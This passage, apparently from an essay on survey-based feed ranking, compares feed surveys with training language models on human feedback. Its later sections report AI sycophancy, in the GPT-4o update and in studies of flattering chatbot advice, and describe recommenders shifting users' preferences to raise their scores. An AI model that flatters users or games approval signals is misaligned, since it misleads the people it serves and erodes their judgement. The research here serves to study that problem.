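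Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, replied that the test was unfair, because the effect of position shows up only in a comparison across many shoppers, which no single shopper could see. They thought it more useful to ask when people can report their reasons than whether they ever can. Ericsson and Simon partly answered that question in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). People can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they do a task, but when asked afterwards why they did it, they often have to infer the reason.

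The replies narrow the claim, but its main lesson for platforms still holds. Someone can know that a video annoyed her without knowing whether the cause was the topic, the music or a bad day at work, so "Were you satisfied?" is a safer question than "What would make your feed better?" Reasons are more useful when the platform can check them. TikTok asks people who call a video inappropriate what was wrong with it. If they say it was sexual or violent, a reviewer can watch the video to check, but a reviewer can't check someone's claim that they keep returning to the app for the news.

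### Predicting the missing answers

To use survey answers in ranking, a platform has to rely mostly on predicted answers. One platform put the typical correlation between its predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, which means its model accounts for about 4% (0.2²) of the variance in the answers. Inconsistent answers can't explain most of the shortfall, because a perfect model would do this badly only if two answers by the same person about the same post had a correlation of just 0.04.

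A model that leaves 96% of the variance unexplained can still be worth using, because a feed doesn't need to know what one person thinks of one post. It only needs to choose somewhat better posts on average. Suppose predictions and answers both follow the normal distribution. The top tenth of posts by prediction then lie, on average, 1.755 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Multiplying by the correlation gives

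0.2 × 1.755 ≈ 0.35

so the average answer about these posts is 0.35 standard deviations higher than for posts in general. For a yes-or-no question to which half of all answers are yes, that is roughly an increase from 50% to 68%.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Gain from picking the top tenth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.70 |
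| 1 | 100% | 1.76 |

The gain is proportional to the correlation (0.2), not to its square (4%), so the 4% figure makes the model look less useful than it is. Still, when the model ranks two posts, it puts the one with the better survey answer first only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The real gain is smaller than 0.35 for several reasons. The calculation assumes that the platform picks posts by predicted answers alone, but a feed also uses predicted actions. The candidate posts have already passed earlier rounds of selection, so they differ less from each other than posts in general. The correlation may also come partly from predicting which users give generous answers, which doesn't help order posts for any one user. If the correlation within each person's answers is only 0.1, the gain falls by half.

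Cunningham and colleagues suggest collecting extra answers for kinds of content and groups of users that the model predicts badly. But a model trained on biased answers will predict biased answers, however many it has. If satisfied people are twice as likely as others to respond for every kind of video, the predictions will be too high but the videos will keep their order. The order can change if the bias differs between kinds of video. Suppose 60% of viewers like a political video, but those who dislike it are twice as likely to answer, while 50% like a cat video, and those who like it are twice as likely to answer. The political video gets 43% favourable answers and the cat video 67%, so a model that predicted survey answers perfectly would rank the cat video higher even though more viewers like the political one.

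### What an answer leaves out

Even if every viewer answered accurately, each answer would cover only one viewer and one item. A video that mocks a schoolgirl may satisfy a thousand of her classmates, and averaging her answer with theirs would barely reflect the harm to her. She may not have seen the video. Asking viewers whether a post is good for the world encourages them to consider her, but the answers still come from her classmates. A platform can ask people directly whether they have been bullied, as Meta does, but it then has to work out which posts were responsible, and some victims don't use the platform.

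Items that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for many people but not for someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of them. That person might truthfully say that each video was worth their time. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their question measures the value of a single recommendation, not of the sequence. A question about the whole session can detect such a problem, but averaging the answers can hide it. If a change makes 10% of users worse off by ten points and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by one point. The platform could look at vulnerable groups separately, but it often doesn't know who belongs to them, and finding out may require health information that people don't want it to have.

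Finally, surveys in a feed reach only people who still use it. If 6,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied and half of the dissatisfied ones leave, measured satisfaction rises from 60% to 75%, even if everyone answers truthfully. If satisfied users are also twice as likely to respond, the survey result is 86%.

A platform running a randomised test can avoid this mistake by measuring satisfied users as a share of everyone who was in the group at the start. That share is 60% before and after the departures, so the apparent improvement disappears. But this method counts everyone who left as not satisfied, and some may have left because they got what they came for or because they had managed to quit. The platform could email them a survey, though people who have just left an app have little reason to answer.

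## Interviews, focus groups and ways of prompting reflection

A survey offers only the answers its designers thought of, and a tap on one of them doesn't show how the person understood the question. An interviewer can ask what the person meant. In a focus group, a moderator leads a few people through a discussion, and they may raise problems nobody at the company had considered. Platforms have used these methods to learn what people want from a feed, to test survey questions, and to explain behaviour that looks contradictory in the logs. Some methods also give people time or information before they answer, in the hope of getting closer to their reflective preferences.

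### Finding out what to ask

A listener who leaves Spotify's home screen after ten seconds may have found the right playlist or given up. To tell these cases apart, Spotify needed to know why people open the app. Mehrotra and colleagues interviewed 12 users and turned their reasons into six survey options, according to *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024). They then showed a survey to a sample of three million users, asking why they had come that day and how satisfied they were with the home screen. More than 100,000 people answered, roughly one in 30. Their answers showed how common each reason was, which 12 interviews could not, and revealed reasons the interviews had missed.

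The categories came from the interviews and the numbers from statistics. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations*, an account of the Spotify work, describes a model that predicts satisfaction from people's actions and their reasons for coming, so the same action can count differently depending on why someone came. Another team later repeated the study for a video service, starting with interviews of user experience experts instead of users.

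Spotify researchers had used a similar approach to study how people find new music. Garcia-Gathright, St. Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Evaluating User Satisfaction with Music Discovery*, found through interviews and surveys that some people play recommended tracks straight through, while others use them as a starting point for exploring. Someone exploring might skip most of a playlist and still be delighted to find one new artist. The paper's model of satisfaction therefore considers people's goals, how far they depart from their usual behaviour, and their strongest response to any one track.

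It is sometimes worth interviewing publishers as well as their audience. Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, told Hendrix that many publishers had complained that they were publishing things they weren't proud of because Facebook's ranking rewarded that content. He says the complaints inspired much of the company's work on better ranking signals. A reader survey could have shown that readers disliked the articles, but not that the publishers did too.

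### Eight people thinking aloud

In a cognitive interview, a participant answers a draft survey question while thinking aloud, and the interviewer asks how they understood it. Bakhshi and colleagues held eight such interviews of about 30 minutes each on their question about returning for more posts like the one just shown. All the participants were from the United States. Half were women, half were infrequent users of the platform, and their age groups ranged from 18 to 65. The interviewers asked participants what the question meant, which content they had in mind, how they had decided on a rating, and whether choosing an option was easy.

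Seven of the eight participants consistently distinguished the question from "worth your time" and "matches your interests". Bakhshi and colleagues cite a rule that 5 to 12 participants are enough to find most comprehension problems. This is reasonable for common problems. If a fifth of users misread a question, a random sample of eight has an 83% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance drops to 34% if only one user in twenty misreads it.

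Eight people are far too few to measure what share of users understand the question. Even with a random sample, a result of seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from just under half to nearly everyone. The sample also can't show how people understand the translations, because all eight were American.

The interviews could also have helped settle whether people answer this question based on their opinion of the video or on their habits. Asking "How did you decide on your rating?" is a good way to find out, but the published results cover only comprehension.

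### Facebook's paid panels

Facebook made much heavier use of qualitative research in the mid-2010s. In summer 2014 it began paying people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to come to an office and comment on their own News Feeds. By July 2015, according to Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products*, this "feed quality panel" had 30 contract workers in Knoxville and about 700 reviewers elsewhere in the United States. Oremus (2016), in *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, instead says the panel had several hundred people in Knoxville from the start. Facebook closed the Knoxville office in late summer 2015 and began expanding the panel overseas.

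A typical panelist rated 60 stories a day from 1 to 5. Panelists also put their feeds into the order they would have preferred, and Facebook calculated a "transposition score" from the result. They wrote a paragraph on why they liked or disliked particular posts, and engineers often discussed these paragraphs at their weekly meetings. The published accounts describe people judging their own feeds, not discussing a common topic, so the panel was closer to a diary with ratings than to the "intense daily focus group" described in MarTech's *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality*.

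The clearest example of its influence concerns viewing time. Max Eulenstein, a product manager, suspected that people who look at a story for a long time like it even if they don't tap anything, though he recognized that they might also stare at shocking stories they don't want to see. The panel's ratings supported his guess, with a qualification. Yu and Tas (2015), in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, explain that one person may spend ten seconds on a story because they enjoy it and another because their internet connection is slow. A better sign of interest was spending much longer on a story than on most others. Ten seconds is stronger evidence of interest from someone who gives most posts two seconds than from someone who gives every post eight. Facebook added this relative measure to its ranking in June 2015.

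Facebook also used ratings more directly. In *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, Zhang and Chen (2016) describe a panel of more than a thousand people a day and a separate daily survey of tens of thousands. People rated each story from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see it. The feed then began to combine the probability that a user would want a story near the top with the probability that they would like, click, comment on or share it. That August, Poynter (2016) reported another ranking signal based on panelists' ratings of how informative stories were. Facebook was therefore using predicted ratings to rank posts several years before its "worth your time" tests.

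It is unclear how much this improved the feed. Facebook ran a test in which users chose between their top post and one ranked lower, but would tell Oremus only that users' choices matched the ranking "sometimes". Lauren Scissors, a researcher who helped run the panel, said that the ranking was getting closer to the order people would choose themselves, but gave no figures. Adam Mosseri, who oversaw the feed, said, also without figures, that giving surveys more weight and users more options had increased engagement and time spent.

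A random sample of 600 people gives almost the same precision for a population of a billion as for one of a million, so it is misleading for Hatmaker, in *Facebook has a super-secret News Feed test squad*, to call Facebook's 600 testers a drop in the bucket compared with its 1.23 billion users. A better objection is that someone who has to write a paragraph about a cousin's holiday photos no longer looks at them as a cousin would. An early version of the panel involved about four hours of work a day, with roughly 100 stories and eight questions about each, according to Digital Trends. Paying people reduces nonresponse bias, and Facebook chose a demographically representative panel, but neither addresses this problem.

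### When the numbers look odd

Facebook normally treats hiding a post as a strong sign of dislike. Its data scientists knew that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. When they looked further, they found that some of these people hid nearly every story they saw, including ones they had liked and commented on. They hid posts to mark them as read, much as people archive email. In *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*, Tas and Wang (2015) announced that Facebook would count hides less for this small group. Neither Tas and Wang nor Oremus says whether Facebook learned the reason by talking to these users.

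Interviews from the same period offer a different explanation for liking a post and then hiding it. Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois studied 40 Facebook users, many of whom complained to her about baby photos. They said they would click "like" on a friend's photo out of obligation, then immediately hide it in the hope of seeing fewer.

The records show the same two actions for both groups, but the groups want opposite things. Facebook could partly separate them by how often they hid posts, and it used this to limit its change to the heaviest hiders. But a platform has to know that both explanations exist before it can look for a way to tell them apart, and a few conversations can be enough to learn this.

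### Why a conversation doesn't produce a weight

In Milli, Pierson and Garg's formula, the best weight on an action is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. Interviews can suggest that likes on baby photos are less faithful than other likes and should therefore get less weight. They can't show how much less, because value-faithfulness is a difference between two rates, and interviews don't measure rates.

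In the earlier example, a like has a true value-faithfulness of 0.2, because users like 30% of the posts they value and 10% of the others. If 12 interviewees discuss ten posts each and value half of them, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.14. It could plausibly come out at 0.06 or 0.34, and the resulting weights would differ more than fivefold. On Facebook's panel, some 730 people rating 60 stories each produce nearly 44,000 ratings a day, which would reduce the margin to about 0.007 if the ratings were independent. Ratings by the same person aren't independent, so the real margin would be larger, but the ratings could still plausibly support a numerical estimate. The panelists' paragraphs helped staff decide what to estimate.

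The variance of the prediction is a property of the platform's model, so users can't report it. They also can't know how a new weight will upset the balance with the existing ones. Even for the small change affecting people who hide everything, Facebook ran an offline simulation, then tested it on employees and on a fraction of users before launch.

Even when people rate their interests precisely, it can be hard to decide how much those ratings should count relative to clicks. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a news service that asks subscribers to rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. The service makes one ranking from these ratings and another from clicks, then merges them. The team found no straightforward way to weight the two rankings. They rely largely on "taste-testing",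 looking at the recommendations and judging whether they seem right, and they aren't satisfied with it.

Time, Oremus and Facebook's own posts don't describe any group discussion that led to a particular engagement weight. The nearest case is viewing time, where conversations helped determine what the new term should measure. A focus group may have changed a weight at some other company without anyone publishing it.

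### What goes wrong in interviews and groups

Focus groups have small samples, as interviews do, and their members also influence each other, so their opinions aren't independent. Salganik, Dodds and Watts demonstrated this effect on musical taste in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). About 14,000 people listened to unfamiliar songs on a website and could download the ones they liked. Some were placed in one of eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Downloads in these groups were concentrated on fewer songs than when people chose without this information, and the most popular songs differed from group to group. If everyone in a platform's only focus group ends up hating a new feature, another group might have liked it. Moderators can reduce the problem by having people write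 down their views before anyone speaks.

The interviewer can affect the answers too. People overstate their churchgoing to interviewers, and they may similarly be reluctant to tell a researcher that they enjoy videos of strangers fighting. Interviewers can also unintentionally suggest an answer by asking a follow-up question only when a reply interests them.

People also find it hard to predict how they would use something they haven't tried. When Facebook introduced News Feed in 2006, users were outraged and hundreds of thousands joined groups against it. A focus group held the month before would probably have advised against it too. But these objections were a poor forecast of behaviour, as people went on to use the feed heavily and it became the core of the product. That heavy use doesn't prove the protesters were wrong about the feed's value, since people may keep using something because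 all their friends do.

Greg Marra, a product manager for News Feed, used a food analogy to argue for asking people what they want. If you only watch people eat doughnuts, he said, you bring them more doughnuts, but if you talk to them, they may say they want fewer doughnuts and perhaps a kale smoothie. It is easy to want a kale smoothie while talking to a researcher, but an interview can't establish whether the person would drink it and be glad they did.

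### Asking again later

One way to get a more considered answer is to wait before asking. For *What to Do on Spring Break?* (2003), Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues had 41 students report how they felt several times a day during a holiday, then asked them again after they returned. The students remembered both more pleasure and more displeasure than they had reported at the time. Their memories, not their reports during the holiday, directly predicted whether they wanted to repeat it.

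If feeds work the same way, a question asked the next day should be better at predicting whether people return than one asked under the video, because people make choices from memory, even when that memory is distorted. The next-day question might not be a better measure of how good the evening was.

Asking people what they regret is a direct way to learn about cases where engagement misleads. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864. They use "tolerance" to mean continuing with something out of initial curiosity after realising that one doesn't want it. To avoid suggesting the word to respondents, they described concrete situations, such as speeding through a video or clicking on a product without buying it. Tolerance was a recurring source of frustration and wasted time. The two surveys can't show whether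 anyone's opinion of the same video changed on reflection, because they had different respondents.

Zou and colleagues then used the reports to reinterpret behaviour. On a video platform with millions of users, they stopped counting signs of tolerance as ordinary interest when training the recommender. Next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%, more than 15 times the gains that Meta and Kuaishou reported from predicting survey answers. The comparison is rough, because 0.67% was the best result from several deployments, and the platforms and definitions of retention differ. Still, asking people once what a behaviour means can take fewer resources than predicting an answer for every video. The method will miss videos that people watch eagerly to the end and regret an hour later, because their behaviour while watching looks like interest.

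### Showing people their own feed

People might also judge a feed differently if they could see what it had filtered out. In Karahalios's study, 62% of the participants hadn't known that Facebook filtered their feed. Her team showed participants the posts Facebook had left out alongside the ones it had shown. Many spent minutes in shock, and one participant compared the discovery to the moment in *The Matrix* when the hero learns that his world is artificial.

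The shock of discovering the algorithm didn't last. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close* (2015), Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues report that participants were mostly satisfied with their feeds by the end of the study. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as they had been before they knew of the algorithm, though they felt more in control. A platform that surveyed them five minutes after the discovery would have recorded a strong reaction and might have mistaken it for their considered opinion.

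Telling people about their own use can also have surprisingly little effect. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people who were reminded of their recent use still underestimated their future use. Predicting use is different from judging its value, but the result is a reason to doubt that a monthly summary of viewing would be enough to make someone reconsider their viewing.

### Deliberating about the rules

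Some questions about a feed, such as how far a platform should limit insults, aren't for one user to settle. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought about 6,000 people from 32 countries together online to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual spaces. The participants answered questions about proposed rules, read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the original questions again. Average support for several of the proposals shifted.

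Before-and-after answers show that the process changed opinions, but not which part of it did. People may have learned something from the experts, found another participant's argument convincing, or gone along with their group. The organisers also decide which proposals to discuss and what the briefing material covers, so participants can't give their opinion on trade-offs that are left out. At Meta's forum, the company chose the subject.

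Such a forum is better suited to choosing principles than to setting exact weights. Participants could sensibly decide whether a feed should show fewer insulting posts even if some users come back less often, but not whether the weight on a predicted comment should be 4 or 5. The group's decision also doesn't establish what an individual prefers, since someone can favour a rule for everyone and still want something else in her own feed.

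### Does reflection reveal values or create them?

All these methods assume that the later or better-informed answer has more authority. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers one explanation of why it might. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from wanting to want it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt thinks that an addict who takes the drug anyway acts against his own will. On this view, a viewer who says she wants to keep scrolling but wishes she didn't has told the platform that she identifies with the wish, not with the desire to scroll.

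Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is just another desire. If a user's wish to stop scrolling conflicts with her wish to go on, calling the first "second-order" doesn't explain why it should take priority. She may only have picked it up from a magazine article about screen time. A survey that asks people what they wish they wanted will collect both wishes picked up this way and wishes people hold on reflection, without distinguishing them.

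Railton instead bases the authority of reflection on information. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and milk will make him feel worse. If he knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton argues that what is good for a person depends on what such a better-informed version of them would want for them.

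The argument is convincing in Lonnie's case because he has made a mistake of fact. Similarly, a person who enjoyed a health video and then learns that its advice was false has a good reason to change her answer, and a platform has a good reason to prefer the new one. The woman who stayed up to watch a video about a celebrity's divorce is less like Lonnie. She knew what the video was about and roughly how late it was. By the next morning she has learned that she is tired, which is relevant, but most of what has changed is her mood and how she would like to see herself.

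Full information may not settle what a person would want. Sobel points out in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that experiencing one kind of life can change how a person would experience another. Someone who has watched serious documentaries for years may no longer be able to experience gossip the way a person who loves it does. If so, her judgment that gossip is worthless comes from how those years have changed her.

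Experimental evidence also suggests that reflection can make a choice worse. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, after asking some of them to write down why they liked or disliked each one. The students who wrote down reasons tended to choose different posters from the others, and some weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues think that people put too much weight on reasons that are easy to express. A user who has to justify her feed may similarly ask for more news analysis because its appeal is easier to explain than the pleasure of watching someone restore an old chair.

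The students' later satisfaction was itself measured by asking them to look back, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection is worthless. It suggests that living with a choice for a few weeks tests it better than thinking about reasons for a few minutes. A platform could run a similar test by asking people what they would like more and less of in their feed, giving a random half the feed they described, and asking everyone a month later how satisfied they are and what they miss. If the people who got the new feed were more satisfied and wanted to keep it, that would be good evidence that their answers reflected something they value. If many wanted the old feed back, the platform would have to take that seriously too, although a month may be too short to get over a habit.

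## Comparison with training language models on human feedback

Chatbot companies face much the same problem as platforms with feeds. They want to give answers that people value, and they find out what people value largely by asking. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This teaches it to write but not to be helpful, so developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Self-report has much more influence here than a survey term has in a typical feed, so this training is useful for studying what happens when a system becomes very good at winning approval.

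### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the classic version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who read several answers to the same request and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers split these rankings into pairs and used them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. It does for answers what a survey prediction model does for posts. The scores have to fit a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

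probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point more than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points more wins 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which makes the choices people actually made as likely as possible. Only differences between scores matter. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so the reward model can't indicate that both answers are bad.

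The language model then writes answers to many requests, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without any restraint it would drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as the reference model. As Li and colleagues set out in adapting the method to video, training maximises

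average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

and the best solution gives each answer

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more the reward counts.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and people prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. The difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 1, the trained model gives the flattering answer 55% of the time, as often as people prefer it. If β is 0.1, it does so 88% of the time, and if β is 0.05, 98%. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among the judges into an answer the model gives almost every time. Feeds exaggerate small differences in a similar way, because they always put the post with the slightly higher score first.

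Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) in a paper of that name, skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula gives r = β log(new probability/old probability) + β log Z. Both answers in a pair reply to the same request, so they share the same Z, and it disappears when we put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ( β [ log(new(A)/old(A)) − log(new(B)/old(B)) ] )

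Developers can now fit the language model to people's choices in one step, by minimising −log of this probability for the answer that won.

Kuaishou's video ranker borrows this loss but changes the reference. The reference is normally a frozen copy of an earlier model, and it keeps training from moving the model too far from that copy. Li and colleagues thought a frozen model would soon be out of date on a platform where tastes keep changing, so they replaced it with the part of their network that learns from questionnaires. That part has already learned from the same answers, so those answers in effect count twice. Removing the loss made the ranking worse in offline tests, so the change seems to work in practice, but the reference no longer limits how far training can go, and the behavioural data have to do so instead.

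### Who judges, and what they stand to lose

A feed survey asks users about items chosen for them, while contractors in the classic method of training on human feedback judge answers to other people's requests. The contractors are paid to answer, so there is little nonresponse bias, but a few dozen people stand in for everyone who will use the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Chatbot companies now also collect users' own opinions, mostly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Like the controls in a feed, these buttons are always available, so the answers come from whoever feels strongly enough to tap.

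Comparisons avoid some of the problems platforms have with rating scales, because a generous rater and a harsh one can agree on which of two model answers is better. But a comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is. Feeds rarely ask for comparisons because people see one item at a time, so Kuaishou has to construct its pairs from separate survey answers. A thumbs-up also rates a model's answer on its own, so someone who gives one to a flattering answer hasn't seen the frank answer they might have received instead.

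The amounts of feedback are hard to compare. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on about 33,000 requests, and a large platform can collect that many survey responses in days. But a reward model starts out as a language model and takes the whole answer as input, whereas Meta's survey models represent a video mainly by predicted user actions. The same number of judgements therefore probably improves a reward model more than a survey model.

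Recommender systems and language model training both combine people's opinions with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. They resemble the weights in a recommender's scoring formula, but they are applied during training, not each time someone uses the product. A developer therefore has to train the model again to change one, while an engineer who changes a weight in a feed can see the new order at once.

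The most important difference is probably who bears the consequences and when. A contractor who approves bad advice about a quarrel doesn't lose a friend over it. The user might, but usually rates the advice before acting on it. A viewer surveyed the morning after wasting an evening on a feed has already experienced most of the consequences, so in this respect feed surveys have an advantage over feedback on advice.

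A feed also chooses among items that other people made, whereas a language model writes its own text. When Facebook gave comments a high weight, publishers took some months to learn what kind of post would benefit. In reinforcement learning, no outside producer has to adapt, because training adjusts the model toward the wording that earns the most reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their own interest. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took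 about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second explanation was more specific and more cautious. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

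An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even though the primary signal hasn't changed. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.5, and the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.7. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.71. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.92 to 0.90. Instagram's engineers had the same problem when they added terms to their feed's formula.

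It is not certain that the thumbs data caused the episode. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison of the model trained with and without that data.

Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and decided to launch because users seemed to like the update. It had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it largely by that approval, so the test could hardly have revealed that approval was the problem. A platform makes the same mistake if it ranks its feed by a survey question and then evaluates the feed with the same question.

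OpenAI now says that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the live tests look good. The testers' doubts were reason enough to look for a problem, as a worrying remark in an interview would be.

### How people rate flattering answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers had endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models endorsed it much more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. These rates count only answers that took an explicit position, which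 the typical model did in just 885 of about 3,000 answers to the ordinary requests.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version in points on a seven-point scale.

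| Outcome | Replies in varied styles (804 people) | Replies labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic advice more highly, even though it made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who got critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them.

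These experiments have no neutral condition, so the table can't show how much of each difference might come from people disliking criticism and how much from their liking praise. The table also rests on the assumption that repairing the relationship would have been better. That is plausible where thousands of strangers agreed that the person was at fault, but less certain in the live chats, where the researchers heard only one side of a private quarrel.

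In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In their longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to discuss personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Throughout, the sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than the neutral group did. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot.

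The benefits didn't extend beyond the chat. The sycophantic group felt no better understood by other people than the neutral group did, and spent about the same amount of time with them. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is small, and the researchers had listed the outcome in advance as exploratory. I wouldn't draw conclusions about loneliness from it, but it shows that someone can keep rating each conversation highly while something else they care about gets slightly worse.

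In another of their studies, 500 people talked briefly with all three versions, unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. So even when people can compare the alternatives, asking which they prefer can differ from asking which gives better advice, much as enjoying an article differs from being better off for reading it.

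Not every experiment finds that people reward flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people rated replies to descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", which glorified the user's point of view. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became excessive. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, except in conflicts about personal relationships, where it rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies.

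The studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with critical ones, which also did worse than neutral replies in Yu and Rau's study. The flattery in Yu and Rau's study was also more obvious, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People seem to rate flattery lower when they recognise it and higher when they mistake it for an impartial judgement. If so, training on ratings will remove effusive praise but keep the agreement, making sycophancy harder to detect.

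### Ratings of conversations that may do harm

Experiments can't ethically expose people to serious harm, so the evidence on worse cases comes from records of real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. For example, some users asked Claude to write romantic messages for them and apparently sent them unchanged.

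Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

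The classifier detects the potential for harm, and the outcome is usually unknown. People who rate conversations also differ from those who don't, and someone in distress may be especially grateful for a reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that ratings will expose harmful conversations. A test on 10,000 conversations would contain fewer than ten with a severe risk of distorted beliefs, and those might well raise the average rating.

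### Systems that change the preferences they are scored on

The problems so far involve a system misreading fixed preferences, but a system can also score well by changing them. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people with strong tastes click more. A recommender that maximises engagement over months can therefore raise its score by shifting users towards those tastes, even if nobody designed it to.

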